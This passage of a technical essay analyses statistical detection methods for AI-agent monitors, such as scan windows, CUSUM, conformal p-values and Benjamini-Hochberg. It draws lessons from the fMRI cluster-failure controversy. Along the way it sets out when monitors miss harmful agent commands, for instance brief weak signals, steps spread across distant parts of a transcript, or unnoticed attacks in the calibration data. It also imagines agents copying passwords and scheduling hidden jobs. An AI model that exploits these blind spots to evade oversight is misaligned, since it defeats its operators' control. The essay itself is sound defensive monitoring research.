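These limits are optimistic at realistic lengths, but harmful tokens are still easier to detect when they are adjacent. If the monitor uses only 100-token windows, a threshold of 5.6 keeps the false-alarm rate for a million-token transcript below 1%. A run of 100 harmful tokens crosses that threshold 90% of the time if the shift is about 0.69 per token. If the 100 tokens are scattered, a test based on the highest single-token score requires a shift of 3.6 per token for the same error rates.

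### Thresholds for windows of different lengths

The plain scan is optimal only for the shortest runs, because it applies one threshold to windows of every length (Walther, 2022, *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*). That threshold has to be high enough for single tokens, which is higher than longer windows need. A million harmless tokens include a million single-token windows, whose highest score is typically about 5, but only 10,000 separate windows of 100 tokens, whose highest standardised sum is nearer 4. Overlapping windows add little, because they share most of their tokens.

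The remedy is to give each window length w its own threshold,

√(2 ln(n/w)) + κ,

where the constant κ sets the overall false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold for long windows would normally mean raising it for short ones. In the limit this costs almost nothing, because the highest sum at each length varies very little around its typical value.

At realistic lengths the formula overcorrects. Walther reports that the longest windows then largely determine the overall threshold and short runs become harder to detect. A more cautious formula, based on work by Sharpnack and Arias-Castro, replaces the square root with √(2 ln[(en/w)(1 + ln w)²]). In a million-token transcript, the new term is 5.4 for single tokens, 5.2 for 100-token windows and 4.5 for 10,000-token windows. An operator looking for a 100-token command would therefore gain much less than the difference between 0.53 and 0.43.

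Another version, the *blocked scan*, groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other and gives each group its own threshold, which the operator finds by simulation. It doesn't depend on a formula for normally distributed scores, so it may suit probe scores better.

The *average likelihood ratio* test averages e^(S²/2) over all windows instead of taking a maximum, where S is a window's standardised sum. This quantity measures how much better a shifted run in that window explains the scores than chance does. A short run raises it in too few windows to change the average much, whereas a long run raises it in many overlapping windows. For a run of 100 tokens in a million, the test needs a shift of 0.61, which is worse than the plain scan's 0.53. By the same formulas, it does better than the plain scan only for runs longer than √n, or 1,000 tokens. Chan and Walther's condensed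 version averages over all the shortest windows and a selection of longer ones, and needs a shift of only 0.43, which is optimal.

Chan and Walther compared the four methods on simulated records of 10,000 scores, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The standardised sum of each run averaged 4, whatever the run's length. When the run was 100 scores long, the plain scan detected it 38% of the time, the average likelihood ratio 28%, its condensed version 36% and the blocked scan 41%. When the run was 5,000 scores long, the plain scan detected it 39% of the time and the other methods between 86% and 91%. The corrections matter a great deal when the signal fills much of the record, but they make little difference for a short command.

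The scan can be computed even for very long transcripts. A million tokens contain about 500 billion windows, but the scan can skip most of them because shifting a long window by a few tokens hardly changes its sum. In a scheme that Walther describes, windows of 64 to 127 tokens start and end only at every 14th token.

### The cost of the wrong window

Many monitors use windows of a single length. If the window length w is greater than the run length k, the best-placed window contains the whole run and w − k harmless tokens. Its sum rises by kμ and has a standard deviation of √w, so the signal is

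kμ/√w.

A shorter window fits inside the run, and its signal is

wμ/√w = √w μ.

The signal is √(k/w) times the ideal √k μ when the window is longer than the harmful run (w > k), and √(w/k) times the ideal when it is shorter. A window four times too long therefore halves the signal, as does one four times too short. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) also notes this sensitivity to window length.

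The rolling attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses ten-token windows. If all tokens in the window have equal weight, detecting a run of ten or more harmful tokens requires a shift of about 1.5 per token. A window as long as the harmful command would require a shift of only 0.71 for a 40-token command and 0.43 for a 100-token one. A single harmful token would have to score about 15 with the ten-token window, compared with 5.3 with a one-token window. The actual probe gives some tokens more weight than others, so its disadvantage on single tokens should be smaller than this calculation suggests.

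A monitor can also treat each step as a window. Suppose a session has 500 steps averaging 1,000 tokens, and one contains the 40-token upload command. If the window includes the tool's output, the signal is 40μ/√1,000, or 1.3μ, a fifth of what a 40-token window would give. If the monitor scores only the agent's own text, perhaps 60 tokens per step, the signal is 5.2μ. The monitor also tests only 500 windows, so its threshold can be lower. By the limiting formulas, the required shift is then about 0.68 per token, almost the same as for a 40-token scan of the whole transcript. Step boundaries are therefore useful if the monitor leaves out long tool outputs.

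### When pooling helps less

The √k gain assumes that neighbouring scores vary independently. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring scores from one detector of hallucinations, which are passages where a language model makes things up. About 22 consecutive scores carried as much information as one independent score. With scores like these, a run of 100 tokens would count as four or five independent scores, so pooling would multiply the signal by about 2 instead of 10. The detector was a recurrent network, which combines information from earlier tokens, so its scores already included some pooling. A probe that scores tokens more independently might gain more from pooling.

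The evidence may also be uneven within the run. Suppose ten tokens in a 100-token command score 2 above normal and the others score normally. The standardised sum rises by only 20/√100 = 2, far too little to detect among a million tokens. Itkin cites a finding that the first token of a hallucinated passage is much easier to recognise than the rest, with an AUC near 0.8 for the first token and about 0.5, no better than guessing, for the others. If harmful commands have one revealing token each, a long window mostly adds noise.

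*Rate-Optimal Detection of Very Short Signal Segments* (Cai and Yuan, 2018) analyses runs in which the signal can vary arbitrarily and even change sign. Adding up the scores can then cancel the signal, so the paper's test adds up the squared scores. When the shape of the signal is known, a run 16 times as long is still detectable with a signal a quarter as strong, but when the shape is unknown and the run is long, the signal must be about half as strong. Monitor scores should mostly rise when something harmful happens, so a plain sum is still a reasonable choice.

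Long windows also magnify small errors in the null distribution. If an agent opens a harmless file of 20,000 tokens that score 0.1 above normal, the standardised sum for the file is about 14, enough to cause a false alarm under any of these thresholds. For a 200-token window inside the file, the same error adds only 1.4. An operator looking for short commands can avoid many such false alarms by leaving out very long windows. Similar errors in the null distribution have produced false clusters in brain imaging.

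### Raising an alarm while the agent works

A live monitor has to decide before it has the rest of the transcript. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for this. It keeps a running total of the evidence and never lets the total fall below zero. In the form that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) give in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the total after token t is

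W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ℓ_t), starting from W_0 = 0.

Here ℓ_t is the log of the ratio of the score's probability if the token is harmful to its probability if the token is harmless. For normal scores and an expected shift of μ, ℓ_t equals μ(z_t − μ/2).

With μ = 1, each token adds its score minus 0.5. The total tends to fall by 0.5 per harmless token and rise by 0.5 per harmful one. Suppose two harmless tokens score 0.2 and −0.6, and then five harmful tokens score 1.4, 0.9, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.8. The total is 0 after each of the first two tokens, then 0.9, 1.3, 2.9, 3.7 and 5.0. Without the floor at zero, a long harmless stretch would build up a large negative total, which the harmful tokens would first have to cancel.

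If the alarm threshold is 4.39, the monitor raises the alarm at the fifth harmful token. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) reports that this threshold gives an average of 500 harmless tokens before a false alarm. A monitor that restarts after every alarm would therefore raise about 2,000 false alarms in a million harmless tokens.

*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) gives a simple way to set a stricter threshold. The probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is at most (n + 1)e^(−h), where h is the threshold. For a million tokens and a 1% false-alarm rate, an h of 18.4 is enough, assuming the null distribution is correct.

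A higher threshold takes longer to reach. If T is the average number of tokens before a false alarm, the average delay in detecting a lasting change is roughly

ln T / D,

where D is the average amount that each harmful token adds to the total. For normal scores D is μ²/2, so the delay is about 2 ln T / μ². With μ = 1, it is about 12 tokens when T is 500 and 37 tokens when T is 100 million. With μ = 0.5, the second figure rises to about 147.

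A delay within a command need not matter. The software can wait for the whole command before running it, so an alarm on the last token can still prevent the harm. The greater danger is that the command ends before the total reaches the threshold.

### Signals that end

When a change is lasting, evidence keeps accumulating, so a higher threshold only delays the alarm. A brief signal provides limited evidence, and once it ends, the total drifts back towards zero, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. With a threshold of 18.4 and a shift of 1 per token, CUSUM would detect the 40-token upload command only about two times in three, and would almost always miss a ten-token command.

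CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for lasting changes, but a monitor can miss a brief change altogether, and Noonan points out that average delay is then not very meaningful. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) instead uses the probability of raising an alarm before the signal ends. It also limits the probability of a false alarm within any short stretch, because false alarms can still be common in some stretches when the average time between them is long.

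In their simulations, the signal shifted the scores by 1 and lasted either 5 to 10 or 7 to 15 observations. These are the detection rates for a version of CUSUM that looks back only as far as the longest expected signal:

| False-alarm probability per stretch | Signals of 5–10, stretches of 10 | Signals of 7–15, stretches of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 85% |
| 1% | 40% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 33% |
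| 0.01% | 6% | 16% |

Even the strictest setting, a 0.01% false-alarm probability per stretch of ten tokens, would be too loose for a long transcript. A million tokens contain 100,000 such stretches, so this setting would produce about ten false alarms. Limiting CUSUM's lookback helps most at strict settings. At 0.01%, it raised detection of the shorter signals from 3% to 6%, but no choice of rule can compensate for a signal that is both weak and brief.

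Itkin's results on real text are also discouraging. The test set contained 2,700 texts written by language models, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination. With false alarms coming after 100 tokens on average, the theoretical minimum detection delay was about 1.3 tokens. CUSUM applied to the recurrent network's scores took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of the hallucinations. Since hallucinated passages averaged 11 tokens, a typical alarm came around when the passage ended.

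A better token score helped more than accumulating evidence did. Replacing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one cut the average delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating evidence with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The comparison is rough because each average includes only the hallucinations that the detector caught, and the detectors caught different ones. Harmful commands may be easier to recognise than hallucinations, but a million-token transcript would need a far lower false-alarm rate than Itkin used, which would make detection harder.

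Researchers have begun to use CUSUM on agents too. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes alarms based on running totals of how surprising several aspects of an agent's behaviour are. An innocent change of activity, such as switching from writing code to reading logs, can also look surprising. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring how each score depends on the earlier ones, instead of assuming a fixed null distribution. CUSUM already has some protection against small shifts. With μ = 1, harmless text that scores 0.1 above normal still lowers the total by 0.4 per token on average.

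### Harm in distant steps

Pooling neighbouring tokens does not help connect harmful steps that are far apart. Suppose copying the password, installing the networking tool and scheduling the nightly job each take 40 tokens with a shift of 1, and the three commands are spread over 300,000 tokens. A window that covers all three has a signal of only 120/√300,000, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A window around one command has a stronger signal, but the other two commands add nothing to its score.

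A monitor can still pool the tokens within each step and then combine the step scores with a method for scattered signals, such as higher criticism. Suppose ten of a session's 500 steps contain harmful 40-token commands with a shift of 0.4 per token, and the monitor scores only the commands. Each harmful step then scores about 2.5 on average, too low to stand out by itself. But on average, fewer than one harmless step would score above 3 by chance, compared with about three of the ten harmful steps.

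An average likelihood ratio can combine scattered scores too. In simulations in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (Walther, 2011), it performed about as well as higher criticism when signals were very rare and better when they were more common. This version does not use the order of the scores, so shuffling the steps would not change the result.

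## How can a false-alarm rate be trusted?

A threshold of 5.6 keeps false alarms below 1% in a million-token transcript only if harmless scores are independent and normally distributed. Real token scores are probably neither, so the actual false-alarm rate could be very different from the calculated one. Brain-imaging researchers relied on similar calculations for more than two decades. Their software was supposed to report a nonexistent effect in at most 5% of studies, but a test on real scans found rates of up to 60% with some common settings.

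### What a brain scan tests

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and measures each one every few seconds, for example while a person alternates between reading and resting. Software then tests whether each voxel's signal followed the task more closely than chance would explain. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts the number of tests at roughly 50,000 for voxels 3 mm wide. At 2 mm, a common setting, the same volume contains about 170,000 voxels.

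If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 170 of those voxels will appear active by chance. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this problem by scanning a dead salmon while they showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A few voxels appeared to respond, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

A Bonferroni correction removes most such errors, but it also misses many real effects because each voxel must be significant on its own. *Cluster inference* uses the fact that real activity usually covers many neighbouring voxels. The software keeps every voxel with a p-value below a first cut-off, usually 0.01 or 0.001, and groups the ones that touch into clusters. It reports only clusters above a minimum size, chosen so that 5% of analyses with no real effect would contain a cluster that large. *Topological cluster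 statistic (TCS)* points out that a significant cluster shows only that at least one of its voxels has a real effect.

The same method would work on a transcript. A monitor could mark every token with a p-value below 0.01 and raise an alarm when enough marked tokens occur in a row.

The minimum cluster size is hard to choose because noise forms clusters too. Neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, and smoother noise forms larger clusters. Two of the main software packages, SPM and FSL, calculated the minimum size from random field theory, which describes the peaks and clusters in smooth random images. A third, AFNI, simulated random images and measured their clusters. All three made assumptions about how the noise in one voxel relates to the noise in others.

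### Two million analyses of people at rest

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested those assumptions on real scans of 396 healthy people, half from Beijing and half from Cambridge, who had no task to do in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, with invented timings such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest. Since there was no task, any activity the software linked to the invented timings was a false alarm.

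Each analysis used 20 or 40 people chosen at random. Some tested whether one group responded to the invented task, and others tested whether two groups responded differently. Two sets of scans, four task timings, four amounts of smoothing, two group sizes and two kinds of test gave 128 combinations. Eklund and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times with five software tools and three ways of setting thresholds, for a total of 1,920,000 analyses. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the rate measured over 1,000 runs would rarely be off by more than 1.4 percentage points.

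| Method | Share of analyses with a false finding |
|---|---|
| Intended rate | 5% |
| Single voxels, corrected for the number of tests | usually 5% or less |
| Clusters, first cut-off 0.001 | often above 5%, but much lower than with 0.01 |
| Clusters, first cut-off 0.01 | up to 60% |
| Clusters of at least 80 mm³, first cut-off 0.001 | 50% to 90% |

The last row comes from 80,000 further analyses that tested an informal rule. Many researchers accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels, or 80 mm³ at the 2 mm setting, without calculating how often noise would produce one. FLAME1, one of FSL's tools, did much better than the others throughout, but only because it overestimates the variation between people when there is no real effect.

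The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reports 3 million analyses and the same pattern. It originally implied that the problem affected some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols, one of the three researchers, regretted that number in *Bibliometrics of Cluster Inference* on his NISOx blog. He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster inference with the 0.01 cut-off, and that another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests. NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) gives the corrected wording, in which the results cast doubt on "a number of fMRI studies" and mainly concern weakly significant findings. The journal first declined the correction because it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later published it.

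### Correlations over long distances

Except in FLAME1, the scores of single voxels closely followed the software's theoretical null distribution, so a researcher who checked only that distribution would have found nothing wrong. The software's assumptions about how the scores of different voxels varied together were wrong.

The software assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance d as

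e^(−d²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets the smoothness. If σ is 5 mm, the correlation is 0.61 at 5 mm, 0.14 at 10 mm and 0.0003 at 20 mm. In the real scans, the correlation was close to this curve at short distances but well above it at long ones. Distant voxels therefore rose together more often than the software expected, and noise formed large clusters more often too.

This would explain why the first cut-off mattered so much. Ten times as many voxels pass a cut-off of 0.01 by chance as pass one of 0.001, and they form larger clusters. The size of a large cluster depends on correlations over long distances, where the assumption was least accurate.

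Smoothness also varied across the brain, but the software applied one average to the whole brain, which made the minimum cluster size too small for the smoothest regions. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate, a smooth region near the middle of the brain, and least common in white matter, which is less smooth.

Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's simulation program. The bug made the program's minimum cluster sizes too small, and the developers fixed it in 2015. It received a lot of press coverage, but AFNI teaching slides from February 2017 describe the assumption about correlation as a much bigger flaw, and one that FSL and SPM shared.

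### How other researchers responded

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the results supported random field theory. Its formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only when the first cut-off is strict, so failure at 0.01 was expected. They consider 0.001 strict enough in most cases. When they compared two groups of Beijing scans at that cut-off, the false-alarm rate was acceptable.

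However, Flandin and Friston used 3 mm voxels, whereas Eklund and colleagues used 2 mm. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) resampled 47 resting scans to smaller and smaller voxels. This added no information, yet the corrected p-values fell steadily, on average to less than half their original size. A strict first cut-off clearly helps, but the acceptable false-alarm rate that Flandin and Friston found may depend partly on voxel size.

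In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), AFNI's developers object to the emphasis on the worst results. They argue that the false-alarm rates were typically much closer to 5%, and call the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but a researcher with one dataset doesn't know whether it is a typical case or one of the worst.

Scott Slotnick questioned the test itself. People at rest still think and daydream, he argued, so their scans contain real brain activity and are not null data. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, gave three reasons for thinking that this did not explain the results:

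- Daydreams would produce false findings only if they followed the invented timings in the same way in many people, and four different timings gave similar false-alarm rates.
- Scans of people doing tasks have the same long-distance correlations once the effect of the task has been removed. So do scans of phantoms, the inanimate test objects used to check scanners.
- When the researchers randomly divided similar people who had all done the same task into two groups, the software found false differences just as often.

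The last reason is the most convincing, because that test used no resting scans. But Slotnick's objection was partly right about tests of a single group. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) investigated why even a method that makes no assumptions about smoothness had raised too many false alarms in some of those tests. The worst results came from a third set of scans, from Oulu in Finland, many of which had a disturbance near the same large vein. The disturbance sometimes happened to match the invented timings, so the supposedly null data contained something real that many people shared, though it did not come from thought. A program for removing such disturbances solved the problem only after the researchers retrained it on Oulu scans. The disturbance cancelled out when the software compared two groups.

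Eklund and colleagues also tried more realistic timings, including ones that differed from person to person, but the false-alarm rates were no lower. They estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the 0.01 cut-off with the faulty methods.

One of their results is especially relevant to monitors, which need very low false-alarm rates. In 18,000 analyses with an FSL tool, they lowered the intended error rate from 5% to 1%. False findings should have fallen by 80%, but they fell by only 31%. Some of the false findings came from disturbances like the one in the Oulu scans, so the smoothness assumptions were not the only cause. Even so, a method that is somewhat wrong at 5% can be much more wrong, in relative terms, at 1%.

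### The cost of stricter thresholds

Researchers could avoid most false clusters by making every threshold stricter, but they would then miss more real effects. In *Cluster failure or power failure?*, Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020) argue that looking only at false alarms is not enough.

In *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) measured how often statistical tests miss real effects. They used scans of 1,000 people to establish which connections between brain regions change during a task, then repeatedly drew smaller groups and checked how often various tests found the same changes. Even with groups of 120 people, for more than half of the connections, cluster inference had less than an 80% chance of detecting the change.

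With 40 people and a medium-sized effect, a test of single connections detected the effect 3% of the time, while cluster inference detected it 53% of the time. Across effects of all sizes, tests that pooled whole networks of connections detected a larger share than cluster inference, partly because pooling made the effects larger. But the changes in this study covered most of the brain, which favours broad pooling. A harmful command occupies a tiny part of a transcript, so broad pooling would dilute it.

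### Correlated tokens and long runs

How far these results apply to transcripts has to be inferred, but token scores have the same two properties that caused trouble in brain scans. Neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, and in Itkin's hallucination detector the correlation between their scores was 0.94. This correlation probably also varies within a transcript, because a log that repeats nearly the same line a thousand times is much more uniform than a conversation.

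In a harmless transcript of a million tokens, a monitor that marks tokens with p-values below 0.01 will mark about 10,000. If tokens were independent, four marked tokens in a row would occur in only about 1% of such transcripts, so the operator might set the alarm to go off at a run of four.

Suppose instead that each marked token has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 10,000 marked tokens then form about 5,000 runs, and about 625 of those contain four or more tokens, so every harmless transcript would raise an alarm. An operator who knew about the 50% chance would require a run of 20 tokens, which brings the false-alarm rate back to about 1%.

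That threshold also fails if the correlation is uneven across the transcript. Suppose 1% of the transcript is a log file in which a marked token has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The log contains about 100 marked tokens in about ten runs, but on average 1.35 of those runs are at least 20 tokens long, so about three quarters of such transcripts would raise a false alarm. Averaged over the whole transcript, the chance that a marked token is followed by another rises only from 50% to 50.4%, so the operator would be unlikely to notice.

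A threshold for single tokens would avoid this problem, because the Bonferroni correction is valid however the tokens depend on one another. Eklund and colleagues' single-voxel tests remained valid for much the same reason. The maximum token score is therefore safer than a run or window when the operator knows little about the dependence, though it loses the benefit of pooling scores across tokens.

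### Calibrating on whole transcripts

Permutation tests gave the right false-alarm rate whenever Eklund and colleagues compared two groups. A permutation test uses the data to measure how large noise clusters are. *Measurement prediction and power analysis for fNIRS and DOT* describes a typical version for recordings of brain activity. The researchers add up the test scores within each cluster, then shuffle the condition labels on the measurements and compute the clusters again. They repeat the shuffle 1,024 times and record the most extreme cluster each time. The p-value of a cluster in the original data is the share of shuffles that produced a more extreme one.

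When the test compares two groups of people, the software shuffles people between the groups and keeps each person's scan intact. This preserves the scan's correlations and uneven smoothness, so the test doesn't need to model them. Shuffling the images within one person's scan would be wrong, because successive images resemble each other. In an earlier study of single scans, Eklund and colleagues found that shuffling (permutation) worked well only in some cases, mainly because of this resemblance.

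Shuffling the tokens would be the equivalent mistake with transcripts, because it would destroy the correlations between tokens and lead the operator back to a threshold of four marked tokens in a row. The operator needs to keep each transcript intact.

An operator with a large collection of harmless transcripts can do this without any shuffling. The monitor processes each transcript exactly as it would in use and produces one final score, which may be a maximum, a window average, a higher criticism score or a language model's rating. If N is the number of harmless transcripts, the p-value of a new transcript is

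p = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high)/(N + 1).

Suppose 4 of 999 harmless transcripts score at least as high as the new one. Its p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.005.

If the new transcript is also harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place when all N + 1 transcripts are ranked by score. With 1,000 transcripts in total, the chance that it ranks in the top five is therefore at most 0.5%. The 1 in the numerator of the p-value counts the new transcript itself. Without it, a transcript that outscored all the others would have a p-value of zero, which no finite collection could justify.

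Statisticians call this a *conformal p-value*. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or about how tokens depend on one another. However, the operator has to choose the probe, the window length and every other setting before looking at the scores from the harmless transcripts. Trying 20 window lengths and keeping the one that gives the fewest alarms on those transcripts would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. The operator should therefore choose the settings on one set of transcripts and calculate the p-values from another.

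Coarse scores also limit the method. If a language model rates transcripts from 1 to 5 and gives 3% of harmless ones a 5, no transcript can have a p-value much below 0.03. Asking the model for a probability or a finer rating may help, if the finer distinctions reflect real differences between transcripts.

### How many harmless transcripts are enough?

With N harmless transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a p-value of 0.00001 takes about 100,000 transcripts. Permutation tests have a similar limit. Eklund and colleagues point out that 5,000 permutations cannot produce a p-value below 0.0002.

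An operator may also want to check a threshold already in use. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the probability of no alarms in N independent harmless transcripts is (1 − r)^N. If no alarms occur, setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

| Harmless transcripts | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate, if none raises an alarm | Smallest possible p-value |
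|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.0033 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.00033 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.000033 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.00001 |

A single alarm among 3,000 transcripts would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Even p-values of 0.00001 or lower would occur about ten times in a million harmless transcripts.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless transcripts the operator happens to collect. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when p is 0.001 or less. With 999 harmless transcripts, a new one has to outscore them all to trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate averages 0.1% over all the collections the operator might have drawn, but about one collection in 20 would give a rate above 0.3%. With 9,999 transcripts, the average is the same, but the rate that one collection in 20 would exceed falls to about 0.16%.

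An operator can use fewer transcripts by fitting a curve to their scores and extending it, but this can greatly underestimate the false-alarm rate at high thresholds. Suppose the operator fits a normal distribution, but the true scores follow a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which looks similar but has somewhat more extreme values. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the actual rate is 4.8%, so a check at that level would seem reassuring. At a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 100,000, the actual number is about 44. A curve can be useful for rough planning, but it relies on the same sort of assumption that failed in brain imaging.

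A probe can score transcripts while the agents are working, so scoring even 100,000 of them may be practical. A language model would have to read 100 billion tokens if each transcript contained a million, and the operator would have to repeat the reading after every change to the monitor's prompt.

### Matching length and kind of work

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between transcripts. If the longest 5% of transcripts produce all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.1% means a rate of 2% among those transcripts. A threshold based on short transcripts can produce far more false alarms on long ones. For example, Kramár and colleagues' 20-head maximum flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

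The simplest solution is to divide the harmless transcripts into groups by length and compare each new transcript only with its own group. The groups should be narrow enough that scores don't rise much between the shortest and longest transcripts in each. But every group needs its own sample. Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1% in each of six groups takes about 18,000 transcripts, or 54,000 if each group is also split into coding, web browsing and office work.

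The transcripts also have to be reasonably independent. A thousand sessions on the same code repository may all contain the same odd file and get similar scores because of it. A set of 3,000 transcripts from only 30 customers provides much less evidence about the next customer than one transcript from each of 3,000 customers would. In that case it is better to keep each customer's transcripts together when dividing the data, as Eklund and colleagues did with each person's data.

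### Harm among the "harmless" transcripts

Like the Oulu scans, a collection of transcripts assumed to be harmless may contain something nobody has noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip among its old test transcripts. If it had used those transcripts as harmless examples during that time, it could have included the one with the tip.

Unnoticed harm in the collection makes the monitor miss attacks, because it raises the scores that a new transcript has to beat. Suppose 20 of 9,999 supposedly harmless transcripts (0.2%) contain real attacks, and that these score higher than all the others. If the monitor raises an alarm at p-values of 0.001 or less, a new attack of the same kind has to rank in the top 10 among itself and those 20 to be flagged. The monitor would miss more than half of such attacks.

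People can guard against this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts in the collection, perhaps the top 50, and removing only those that turn out to be harmful. Removing harmless transcripts because of their high scores would lower the threshold, and similar transcripts would then raise false alarms in use.

### When the traffic changes

A conformal p-value is reliable only if new harmless transcripts resemble the ones used for calibration. A new version of the agent's model can suddenly make them differ, especially for a probe, because the model's activations change. New tools, new customers and longer tasks can also make them differ.

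A small change in the traffic can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, and then 5% of sessions begin to use a new tool whose output falsely sets off the monitor 10% of the time. The overall rate rises to about 0.6%, and most of the false alarms now come from the new tool.

If only the proportions of familiar kinds of work change, the operator can correct for this by weighting the harmless transcripts. For example, if coding sessions make up half of the collection but 90% of new traffic, each coding transcript should count as 1.8 and each of the others as 0.2. If the new traffic involves a tool that doesn't appear in the collection, weighting can't help, and the operator has to gather new harmless transcripts.

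The p-values can reveal many such changes without anyone labelling a transcript. If nearly all sessions are harmless and the traffic hasn't changed, about 10% of new transcripts should have p-values of 0.1 or less. With 10,000 new transcripts and about as many in the collection, that is about 1,000 transcripts, give or take 40. A count of 1,300 would show that something had changed. The check is much weaker at the levels that matter most. Only about 10 of the 10,000 transcripts should have p-values of 0.001 or less, and that number could double by chance.

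Replacing old transcripts with recent ones keeps the collection up to date, but if agents gradually begin to do something harmful that nobody has recognised, the new transcripts will include it. The threshold will rise as the behaviour becomes more common, and the monitor may stop flagging it. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed set of known attacks and checking after each update that the monitor still catches them.

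## How should alarms be controlled across many transcripts?

When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful and the monitor catches 80% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it raises 8 true alarms and about 10 false ones.

If π is the share of transcripts that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

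πs / (πs + (1 − π)a).

Half the alarms are true when a is about equal to πs, which is 0.008% in this example.

Few monitors may be that good. If scores are normally distributed, a monitor that catches 80% at a 1% false-alarm rate would perform like this as the operator raised the threshold:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful transcripts caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
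| 1% | 8 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5.3 | 100 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 2.9 | 10 | 78% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 1 | 42% |

With a threshold high enough for 90% of alarms to be true in the long run, the monitor would catch only about 4% of harmful transcripts.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a way to choose the cut-off from the p-values themselves, so that the false discovery rate (FDR) stays below a target q. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* gives the steps, which for m transcripts are:

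1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with the limit (i/m) × q.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
4. Flag that transcript and every transcript with a smaller p-value.

Suppose an operator has ten transcripts and a target of 10%. The last four p-values are 0.37, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.94, all far above their limits. The first six are:

| i | p-value | Limit | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni at 10% |
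|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | flag | flag |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | flag | flag |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | flag | |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | flag | |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | flag | |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | | |

The procedure flags five transcripts. It includes the third, although that transcript's p-value of 0.033 is above its own limit, because the fifth is within its limit. The Bonferroni correction uses a cut-off of 0.01 for every transcript and flags two. The procedure can use a higher cut-off of 0.05 because ten harmless transcripts would produce, on average, only 0.5 p-values that low. Five of the ten p-values are 0.05 or less, so about a tenth of those five should be false alarms.

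The procedure's advantage over Bonferroni depends on how many transcripts have very small p-values. With 100,000 transcripts and nine alarms, the cut-off is 9/100,000 × 0.1, or 0.000009, compared with 0.000001 for Bonferroni. An operator who gets p-values by ranking each transcript against a collection of harmless ones needs about 111,000 harmless transcripts to get a p-value as low as 0.000009. With only 9,999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and the procedure raises no alarm unless at least 100 transcripts reach it, so if only ten harmful transcripts did, none would be flagged.

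*Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites a similar guideline of about 10,000 reference samples for each of 1,000 hypotheses at a 5% target. Its remedy is to let related hypotheses share information. Transcripts from the same customer might be related closely enough for this, but the operator would have to model how they are related.

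When a batch contains nothing harmful, every alarm is false, so the false share is 100% whenever there is any alarm. A 10% FDR target therefore allows false alarms in one harmless batch out of ten. NISOx's *Software* page points out that a family-wise method gives the same protection in this case.

### How much dependence the procedure tolerates

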